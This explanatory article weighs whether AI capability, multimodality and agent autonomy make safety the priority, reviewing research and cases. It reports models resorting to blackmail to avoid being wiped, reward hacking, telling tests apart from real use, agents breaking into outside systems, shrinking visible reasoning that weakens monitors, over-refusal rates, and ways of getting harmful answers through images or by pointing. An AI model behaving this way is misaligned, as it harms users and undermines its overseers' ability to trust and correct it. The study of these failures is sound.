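# Whether rising AI capability, multimodality and agent autonomy make safety the dominant problem

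## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or the pursuit of unintended goals. Many researchers in the field believe it has become the dominant problem in AI, meaning the one that should take priority over the others. They argue that the range of possible harm is widening faster than protective measures improve, because AI systems can do more each year, work with more kinds of data, and increasingly act without a person approving each step. Critics respond that the risks are overstated, that the concern is premature, or that it draws attention from harms AI already causes.

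The disagreement is partly about facts, partly about priorities and partly just about words. "Agent", "autonomy" and "misalignment" each have looser and stricter meanings, and an argument that holds under one meaning can fail under another.

### The terms

A *model* is a trained computer program that turns an input into an output. A *system* is what people use, and it combines one or more models with other software, such as a chat window, content filters and web access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. The same model can be harmless in one system and risky in another.

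A *capability* is what a system can do on a specified kind of task, such as translating a landlord's letter from Portuguese well enough for the tenant to act on it. It is distinct from what the system tends to do and what its owner permits. A system that could forge a convincing letter from the landlord has that capability even if its developer has trained it to refuse. Capabilities are also uneven, which researchers call "jagged". Bengio and colleagues describe systems of 2025 that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

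A *modality* is a kind of data that a system takes in or produces, such as text, images, sound, video or protein sequences. A *multimodal* system works with more than one modality, like a phone assistant that uses a photograph of a leaking boiler to explain aloud which valve to close.

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. For example, a chatbot can list trains to Lyon, but an agent can also open the railway's website, compare the fares and buy the ticket. Developers make an agent by connecting a model to software that gives it a memory, a browser and other tools. The model plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans the next.

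*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. The ticket agent has little autonomy if it must show its owner the basket before paying, and much more if it has a saved card and a standing instruction to rebook whenever a train is cancelled. The model may be the same in both cases, so autonomy depends on the deployment as well as the model.

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm. Examples include a €200 limit on the ticket agent's card and training a model to refuse certain requests.

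*Misalignment* means that a system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. For example, if a shop trains its customer-service agent by rewarding it each time a customer clicks "resolved", the agent may learn to promise refunds that nobody has issued, because the promise gets customers to click. This is *reward hacking*, a route to misalignment in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

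### Four kinds of harm

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match skilled people across most intellectual work. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort harms by who or what is at fault, because they think different faults call for different remedies.

In *misuse*, a person deliberately uses the system to do damage, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. The remedies aim to keep dangerous capabilities from that person through refusals, checks on who may use the system, monitoring, and security against theft of the model.

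A *mistake* involves no adversary. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a power grid without the information that one transmission line needs maintenance. The agent overloads the line, which burns out and causes a power outage. Ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, does much to address such mistakes.

Shah and colleagues use *misalignment* more narrowly than the general definition above, to mean that a system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. Their example is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checking, even though it has information showing they are wrong. The first defence is better oversight during training. The second, borrowed from computer security, is to treat the AI as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring.

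*Structural harm* arises from many people, organisations and AI systems together, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented it. For example, if every developer cuts a month of testing because its rivals have done so, the public may end up with worse-tested systems, and no single company could have changed that outcome by keeping its full testing period. The remedy is new norms or institutions, which no developer can supply alone.

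The weak point of this scheme is the boundary between mistakes and misalignment. It depends on what a system "knows", a word that Shah and colleagues concede they use very broadly. They apply it to a bias that a model has absorbed in training, rather like an instinct, and to cases where the system hides nothing. An investigator who finds a deleted database may be unable to tell whether the cause was a mistake or misalignment. The distinction is still worth keeping, since ordinary testing can catch most mistakes but may miss a system that behaves well only while being tested.

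The four also overlap in practice. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Remedies can also work against each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will do so for a terrorist too. They think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. If they are right about present methods, safety can't be treated as a single quantity that rises with effort.

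### The argument in five steps

The case for putting safety first runs as follows.

1. AI systems are growing more capable, handle more modalities and act with less supervision.
2. Each of these trends widens what can go wrong.
3. Safeguards do not keep pace.
4. Some of the possible harms are catastrophic, meaning very large in scale, or irreversible.
5. Safety therefore deserves priority over other AI problems.

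Step 1 is the easiest to support. In late 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and agents that run on such models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, according to Bengio and colleagues, agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour. ("Reliably" is a stricter standard than "often", so this comparison overstates the jump.) In January METR (2026), a research group that rates agents by the length of the tasks they can finish, enlarged its test set, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Progress in mathematics has been faster still. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, but had found a new related result. On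 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of people compiled it within a day, and volunteers certified it as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that separate checks at the University of Waterloo, one using an independently written checking program, found no errors.

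Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for mistakes, since a more competent system makes fewer of them. Step 2 therefore needs a separate argument for each trend and each kind of harm. The argument from autonomy is the most direct. Bengio and colleagues observe that when an agent acts by itself, people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

Step 3 compares two speeds, but the evidence usually covers only one of them. Bengio and colleagues judge current techniques for managing risk to be "improving but insufficient", which is compatible with safeguards catching up. They report that attacks on a model's refusals have become harder, though users can still sometimes get harmful material by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller ones. More troublingly, they find that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to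 exploit loopholes in the test, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. During 2026, agents being tested broke into real outside systems. The Riemann proof was a lucky case because Lean could check it line by line, however far it went beyond what human readers could follow. Few of the jobs that people hand to agents come with such a checker.

The central example for step 4 is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in late 2025, found that systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in the relevant areas. A more mundane example of irreversibility is that a developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them, whatever people later discover the model can do.

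Step 5 does not follow from the other four alone. It also needs a comparison with other AI problems, such as lost jobs or biased decisions, some reason to think that extra effort on safety would help, and a definition of "priority", which could mean the problem that does the most harm, is most urgent or should be funded first. The largest international assessment, by Bengio and colleagues, does not provide these. It makes no policy recommendations, and its 2026 edition was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capability, leaving out the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects that the 2025 edition had covered. Its findings are relevant to steps 1 to 4, but they cannot show how safety ranks against problems it leaves out.

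### How the claim developed

The worry is much older than today's AI systems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) traces it to 1965, when the computer scientist I. J. Good reasoned that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, writing with the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, warned that the long-term effect of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all. Many working researchers were impatient with such concerns. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, a podcast interview for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recalled that speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted on discussing only short-term issues.

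A group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to give the subject firmer ground in June 2016. Previous discussion, wrote Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, had been "very hypothetical and speculative". The group's paper set superintelligence aside and looked at accidents in ordinary machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five research problems with the help of an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

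- The robot knocks over a vase because that way is quicker (harmful side effects).
- Its designers reward it for an office free of messes, and it switches off its own vision so as to find none (reward hacking).
- It has to treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, but cannot ask the staff about every object (oversight that is too expensive to give often).
- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration).
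- It carries habits from the office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (a change of environment after training).

Amodei and colleagues then named three trends that could make such problems worse: reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards), more complex agents and environments, and growing autonomy. Steps 1 and 2 are already recognisable in these trends, although multimodality is missing. Amodei and colleagues expected research on accidents to matter more as AI advanced, and they also strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness and the economic effects of AI.

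In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk that AI could cause human extinction as "a global priority", like nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The statement was kept short because, according to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion.

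The sentence ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but does not compare that danger with other problems in AI. It therefore does not quite prove that experts put safety first, though people often cite it as proof. The accompanying press release called it crucial to address the harms that people were already feeling. The wording has nonetheless become a standard measure of opinion. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put it unchanged to an audience at Harvard in March 2026.

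Governments took up the subject in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the countries present commissioned a regular scientific assessment. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025. But at the Paris summit the following month, as Brookings notes with approval, policymakers moved away from *existential risk*, the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The second report followed in February 2026, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its contributors agreed that AI capabilities had improved faster than many experts anticipated, but differed on how severe the risks may become and whether present safeguards will be adequate.

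## Does greater capability mean greater risk?

More capable AI is more dangerous in some respects and safer in others. The balance differs for misuse, mistakes and misalignment, and it depends as much on how people use a system as on its capabilities.

### How capability raises risk

Many AI skills are *dual-use*, meaning they serve harmful and beneficial purposes equally well. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's patient-records software can help technicians repair it, or help a gang lock the records and demand a ransom. The developer can train the model to refuse criminal requests, but the gang can pose as hospital technicians.

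Greater AI capability also reduces the expertise that a crime requires. Bengio and colleagues report that underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI hacking tools and AI-generated ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), which lets less skilled criminals launch attacks. Even if the best hackers gained nothing from AI, attacks could still increase because more people could carry them out.

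People also delegate more to a system that works well. An accountant who checks every figure from an unreliable assistant may check less once it has gone six months without an error, and then let it run the payroll. Any error is now more damaging and takes longer to notice.

A misaligned system gets better at finding loopholes as it becomes more capable. Suppose a clinic trains a scheduling system to reduce patients' recorded waiting times. A weak system can only rearrange appointments, but a stronger one may find that cancelling and rebooking an appointment resets the recorded wait. The measure was always faulty, but the clinic had no reason to notice while the system was too weak to exploit the fault.

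### How capability lowers risk

The most obvious benefit of greater capability is fewer mistakes. Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems generally became more reliable during 2025. The systems were less prone to *hallucination*, in which a model states false information as fact, but they still commonly made mistakes on more complex tasks.

More capable systems also interpret instructions more accurately. If an office manager tells an agent to "clear out the old invoices", a weak agent may delete everything from before January, including unpaid invoices. A stronger one is more likely to work out that the unpaid ones should stay, or to ask. Some of the accidents that Amodei and colleagues imagined for a cleaning robot in 2016 also look less likely today, because current models can identify the danger of using a wet mop near an electrical outlet.

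However, the loopholes remain even when a system understands what people want. The clinic's system might be able to explain that patients want to see a doctor sooner, but its training rewarded it for the recorded number.

The third benefit is better tools for defenders. Google's Big Sleep agent helped find a critical flaw in a widely used database program, of a type that can let an attacker take control of a computer. Defenders can run such agents on their own code before they release it, and may eventually use AI to rewrite old software in safer forms. But defenders need more reliable tools than attackers, who can use one that fails nine times out of ten. A power company, for example, needs good evidence that an AI tool is reliable before letting it alter control software, and Bengio and colleagues note that there is no standard way to provide that evidence.

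### Expected harm

One way to weigh these effects against each other is to estimate the total harm that a system can be expected to cause:

*expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × severity*

The failure rate is the share of uses that go wrong, and severity is the average harm per failure.

A hypothetical assistant that pays household bills makes 1 million payments a year. It pays the wrong account in 1% of cases, at an average cost of €20, so its 10,000 failures cause €200,000 of harm. The next version fails only 0.1% of the time, so banks build it into their apps and use rises to 50 million payments a year. At the same average cost, its 50,000 failures cause €1 million of harm. The total harm is five times larger even though each payment is ten times less likely to go wrong.

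Total harm would drop below its original level if the failure rate fell below 0.02%, or one payment in 5,000, at 50 million uses, or if use stayed under 10 million at a failure rate of 0.1%. The banks could also achieve this without any improvement in the model if they reversed most wrong payments within a day and so brought the average loss below €4. But the average loss could also rise, since customers who trust the assistant with the gas bill may later trust it with the deposit on a house.

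The company might reasonably object that people make mistakes too. If customers paying by hand pick the wrong account 0.5% of the time, they would make 250,000 errors in 50 million payments, so the assistant has prevented 200,000. In the example, harm *from AI* has risen fivefold while harm from wrong payments has fallen, and anyone arguing about priorities needs to be clear about which of the two they are counting.

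The average can also hide the most harmful failures. Suppose one of the 50,000 failures sends €10 million of a pension fund's money to a thief. That failure does ten times as much harm as all the others together, and a company that had studied only the first 10,000 failures might not have seen one like it. Much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk concerns such failures, which are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency from experience.

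Misuse fits the formula less well than mistakes do, because attackers deliberately look for failures. If a safeguard fails on a random 1% of harmful requests, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody closes the account first. A failure rate that would be excellent for bill payments can therefore be poor protection against someone who keeps trying.

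Bengio and colleagues report that improved reliability greatly increased the commercial deployment of real systems, as in the example. By the time of their report, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. But without comparable figures for failures and their severity, nobody can tell whether the total harm from mistakes is rising or falling.

### The evidence on computer attacks

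The evidence that capability increases misuse is strongest for hacking. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system working by itself found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some they had not planted. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

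Such results don't translate directly into attacks. Bengio and colleagues describe a system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved no problems in a professional one. Most tests also measure one skill at a time and often give the system the program's source code, which a real attacker may not have.

AI's contribution to the growth in actual crime is even harder to determine. By one industry count, the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7% in a year. Bengio and colleagues think AI played a limited and probably secondary part in that trend, but very likely contributed to the rise in phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. Better detection may explain some of the recorded increase in attacks. Overall, they found that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or more numerous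 and had not created new kinds.

That finding is moderately reassuring, because defenders already know how to counter familiar attacks, for example by installing updates promptly. But how quickly they must install them depends on how quickly attackers work. A hospital that takes three weeks to install an update is at greater risk if criminals need two days to exploit the flaw than if they need two months.

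The finding also predates newer models, which have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Whether this makes the software safer depends on who finds the flaws first and how fast someone fixes them. Fixing flaws may be slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) warns that models now find so many bugs that people are struggling to confirm and fix them all.

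### The HAWK case

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited breaking encryption as an example of a task that required more precise numerical reasoning than AI systems had. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a *digital signature scheme*. Browsers use such schemes, for example, to check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

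HAWK relies on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the scheme starts from a highly structured lattice and disguises it. To break the scheme, an attacker has to recognise that the disguised lattice and the original are the same shape seen from different angles. Mathematicians had already proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but they did not know whether this was possible until Claude found such a symmetry.

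The attack greatly weakened HAWK-256, the smallest version of the scheme. Experts had estimated that recovering its secret key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the new attack needs about 2³⁸, some 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. Larger versions remain impractical to break. But to restore the intended security, users would have to double the size of the keys, which would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction. The designers withdrew HAWK from the standardisation process.

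The case supports the worry about capability in one important way. The researcher who worked with Claude had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, which a government or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford.

How much difference the AI made is less clear. Two cryptographers, Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already made progress towards the attack, and Van Gent believes that only "one modest step" was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that the harder part is finding the right direction. On this account, Claude brought the discovery forward, perhaps not by much, and contributed less than the headline suggests.

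The discovery was also good for security. No one was using HAWK to protect anything yet, and the public review was meant to expose such weaknesses before anyone did. Anthropic told the designers in June, before publishing. If HAWK had been in use across the internet, and someone with $100,000 had found the weakness and kept quiet, the same 60 hours of work might have let a criminal forge signatures. Whether the same capability helped or harmed security depended on when the weakness was found and who found it.

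Defenders may run short of time when verifying attacks that AI finds. In a companion result, Claude improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still wholly impractical, and it doesn't affect the full cipher. Claude found it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because they could run it and see that it worked.

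### The evidence on biological weapons

The evidence here supports the same conclusion, but much less directly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. This matters because people usually learn why experiments fail by working in a lab, and a novice can't easily look that up. Since then, models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of the biological and chemical knowledge relevant to misuse.

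A novice who knows how to make a weapon would still have to obtain equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Researchers therefore run *uplift studies*, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Having volunteers make a weapon would be dangerous and possibly illegal, so the studies usually use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

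The early uplift studies found little or no effect, and their results were generally not statistically significant. A more recent study found that AI without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with tasks used as proxies for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues caution that the earlier studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and quickly went out of date as models improved, so they seem to offer little reassurance. The finding "outperformed 94% of experts" also doesn't measure how many more people could now start an epidemic.

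In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. This makes sense in terms of expected harm, because any given user may be very unlikely to succeed, but the harm would be so severe that a developer cannot ignore the risk. Evidence that would seem weak for credit-card fraud can therefore justify precautions here.

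### Do safeguards improve along with capability?

Some safety tests largely measure capability. A model that knows more facts will usually do better on a truthfulness test, even if its developer has done nothing new to make it honest, while a model that knows more virology will look worse on a test of dangerous knowledge. An overall safety score can therefore rise or fall depending on which tests it includes, and a rise does not show that safeguards have kept pace with capability. To find out whether they have, researchers need to look at dangers that greater capability does not remove by itself and check whether the methods for dealing with them still work on stronger systems.

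In one case at Anthropic, safety training fell behind what models could do and how they were used. In 2025 its researchers placed models in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a gap in training was largely responsible for Claude's behaviour. The safety training of the Claude 4 models had consisted mostly of conversations, which had been sufficient for models that people mainly chatted with but did not prepare them to act through tools.

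The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI faced similar dilemmas and declined to do the wrong thing. Its rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three kinds of test, fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

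More surprisingly, a set of quite different examples, about one twenty-eighth the size, produced the same improvement. In these examples, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader assessment, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass the blackmail test.

The distinction matters because training directly on a test can make the test useless. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas, so the blackmail score alone would have been misleading.

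Kutasov and colleagues provide evidence that safeguards can catch up, and that the right kind of training carries over to new situations. But they acknowledge that they ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that they have no systematic evidence of how the methods will work as models grow. They also don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it to, so the clinic with the faulty waiting-time measure would still have to fix the measure.

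The effects of training also depend on what came before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but first trained each on documents describing a different set of intended values. The models ended up with different values. Developers can use this earlier stage as another tool, and Li and colleagues used it to reduce misbehaviour substantially. But developers also can't judge a set of training examples in isolation, because the same examples may teach another model something else.

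### How stronger models fail

Even if stronger models fail less often, it matters how they fail. A system that makes scattered errors calls for different precautions from one that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference by giving models the same task at least 30 times, in most of their experiments, and splitting the error into two parts:

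*error = bias² + variance*

*Bias* is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer. *Variance* is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which ranges from 0 (all bias) to 1 (all variance).

Because incoherence is variance's share of total error, it can rise while a model improves. For example, a small model might have a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large one a total error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. Incoherence is then 25% for the small model and 60% for the large one, although the large model has less of both kinds of error.

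The clearest result concerned the length of the task. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Part of the explanation might be that long tasks are harder. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the *same* question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. (For agents, which may take hundreds of steps, there is the further problem that early errors affect later ones.)

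Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a simplified experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a mathematical target. Larger models learned the target faster than they learned to move towards it reliably.

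Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, some standard precautions against accidents should help. For instance, averaging several attempts reduced the scatter in proportion to the number of attempts. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions such as bank transfers, which take effect on the first attempt.

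The conclusion is weaker than it may appear because Hägele and colleagues tested models on tasks with well-defined right answers. They worry that consistent error would come to dominate where developers have specified the goal badly, because a more capable model would pursue that goal more consistently. In the clinic example, a weak scheduling system might use the rebooking trick occasionally, while a strong one would use it every time. The models they tested are also well behind those of late 2026, so the trends may not hold at the current frontier.

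### When capability weakens a safeguard

Besides training, developers can use a model's written reasoning as a safeguard. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another program can read it for signs of trouble. This kind of monitoring can't catch a bad plan that the model doesn't write down, and there is fairly direct evidence that greater capability is making it less effective. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

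Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of models, is responding in part by developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These monitors might restore what developers are losing, or even improve on it, but for now developers have to build the replacement while the existing method is getting worse.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained "very worried" about future ones (evhub, 2025). These views are compatible because a misaligned system can do more harm as it becomes more capable, even if it misbehaves no more often. A 1% rate of misbehaviour may be tolerable in an assistant that can only draft emails for someone to approve, but it would be much harder to accept in a system that could hack into a bank. Kutasov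 and colleagues judged in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for a tendency such as blackmail to pose a catastrophic risk.

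## What images, sound, video and other data types add

Multimodality affects risk in three ways. People can mislead a model through pictures and sound as well as text. A model that produces pictures, voices or protein sequences can cause harms that ordinary text cannot. And a model that can see can work where text is of little use, such as on a computer screen or in a warehouse or laboratory.

Researchers have studied misleading inputs most closely and found real weaknesses that can often be fixed. Harmful outputs already hurt people, mainly through sexual abuse and fraud. Access to new settings could matter most for catastrophic risk, but that depends heavily on how much autonomy people give the system.

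### Why refusals learned on text may not carry over

Developers built many *vision-language models*, which take in both images and text, by training a text-only model, teaching it to refuse harmful requests, and then attaching a vision module. The combined model can fail to refuse such requests.

1. The language model turns a request into long lists of numbers, called its *internal representation*.
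2. During safety training, the model learns to refuse requests whose representations resemble those of the harmful examples.
3. The vision module turns an image into lists of numbers too, and the language model processes them together with the text.
4. These numbers differ systematically from those that text produces, so they shift the representation of the whole request.
5. A request that the model would have refused as text may now look unlike anything in its safety training, and the model answers it.

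This account goes back to Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They used 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model didn't need in order to answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the requests with the picture and 1.9% without it. With a blank image the rate was still 56.9%, so the content of the picture was hardly the problem. (On a second set of requests the gap was much smaller, 21.5% against 12.7%.)

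To test the explanation, Liu and colleagues tried to undo the shift while the model was running:

*corrected representation = original + α × (text only − text with a meaningless image)*

The term in brackets estimates how the mere presence of an image affects a request, and α sets the strength of the correction. The correction cut the rate of unsafe answers from 61.5% to about 3% without retraining, with a small loss on two tests of general ability. The model had evidently kept its ability to refuse, but the image had suppressed it.

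Newer models mostly avoid this simple failure. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them and found that adding an image barely changed how often most of them refused harmful written requests. Qwen3-VL-32B, for instance, refused 97.8% of such requests without an image and 97.0% with a blank one.

Harmful content in the image itself is still a problem. When the researchers showed the models a picture of a harmful activity and asked in neutral words for the steps to perform it, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across models. When the image contained the harmful request as text, the rates ranged from 62% to 100%. The models seem to recognise harm more reliably in written words than in pictures.

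Li and colleagues also looked for the parts of each model that produce refusals. For text, they found an average of 88 *neurons* (individual units of the network), less than 0.01% of the total, and disabling them substantially reduced refusals. For images, they found at most nine, and disabling those had no consistent effect. Whatever the models have learned about harmful images appears to be spread thinly across the network, which makes it harder to find and strengthen.

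The internal signal that accompanies a model's refusals of text may still be usable for images and video. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) amplified this signal while models were processing pictures. At first the models refused harmless pictures too, because the effect of any image resembled the refusal signal. The researchers then measured the average effect of plain coloured images and subtracted it. After that, harmful and harmless pictures separated much better, and the text signal improved refusals on both images and video. The models had apparently already represented much of the harm without acting on it.

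### Pointing instead of answering

The form of a model's answer can also affect whether it refuses. In *visual grounding*, a model answers by marking a place in an image with a point or a box, which an agent might then click or a robot arm might reach for.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, October 2026) compared 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair shared an image and an intent, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a location in the image. In one example, the researchers showed a model a picture of a divided neighbourhood and asked which group of people used drugs. The model replied that the image contained no evidence of this, but when asked to mark the group, it drew a box.

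On a test set of 659 directly harmful requests, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% when answering questions and 9.7% when pointing. Five models averaged 62.9% when answering and 19.4% when pointing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 93.6% and 74.1%, but every model refused less often when pointing on all three test sets. On a test of social bias, one model's written reasoning argued for refusal in 64.5% of requests, but the model then marked a target in more than 99% of those cases, so anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have wrongly expected it to refuse.

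Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on refusals of harmful pointing requests, mixed with harmless requests and ordinary pointing tasks. Its refusal rate on harmful pointing requests rose from 9.7% to 96.5%, and it remained just as good at ordinary pointing. Its refusal rate also rose from 4.9% to 68.9% on requests about dangerous situations involving robots, which the training had not covered.

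Both sides of the wider argument can use this result. Those who think safeguards are falling behind can cite the fact that a model with reasonable protection in conversation had almost none when it answered with a box. More of the usual training would not have helped, so developers had to know about the gap before they could close it. When the researchers trained with only refusals in question form, the refusal rate for pointing fell to 1.8%.

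People who think safety is a manageable engineering problem can point out that fine-tuning closed most of the gap and that the improvement carried over to an unfamiliar kind of danger. The remaining disagreement is about whether developers will find such gaps before anyone gets hurt. The experiment can't settle that, and it included only two fine-tuned models, both small.

Repairs can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. After the fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly refused 24.7% of the harmless but alarming-looking requests in a separate test, up from 15.3%. Some other methods raise wrongful refusals much more. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that one method cut successful attacks on a model from 58.1% to 2.8% but raised wrongful refusals from 30.7% to 71.7%. With the paper's own method, the model was equally well protected and wrongly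 refused fewer requests, though still 55.9%. These tests use deliberately tricky cases, such as the instruction "Shoot!!" with a photograph of a basketball game, so the rate in everyday use would be lower.

### Speech and sound

Speech models have had less scrutiny. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 of them and found that only 11 had a documented safety evaluation, usually in English alone. It then tested eight models in five languages with harmful requests, some recorded by volunteers and the rest written and accompanied by silence or background noise. Unsafe answers ranged from 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 to 21.9% for Voxtral, an open model. The overall rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other four languages, although all four are widely spoken European languages.

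The figure for GPT-realtime-2 is low partly because the model misunderstood some requests. Another 9.9% of its answers were harmless only for that reason. If the model gets better at understanding speech but its safety training doesn't improve, some of those answers could become unsafe.

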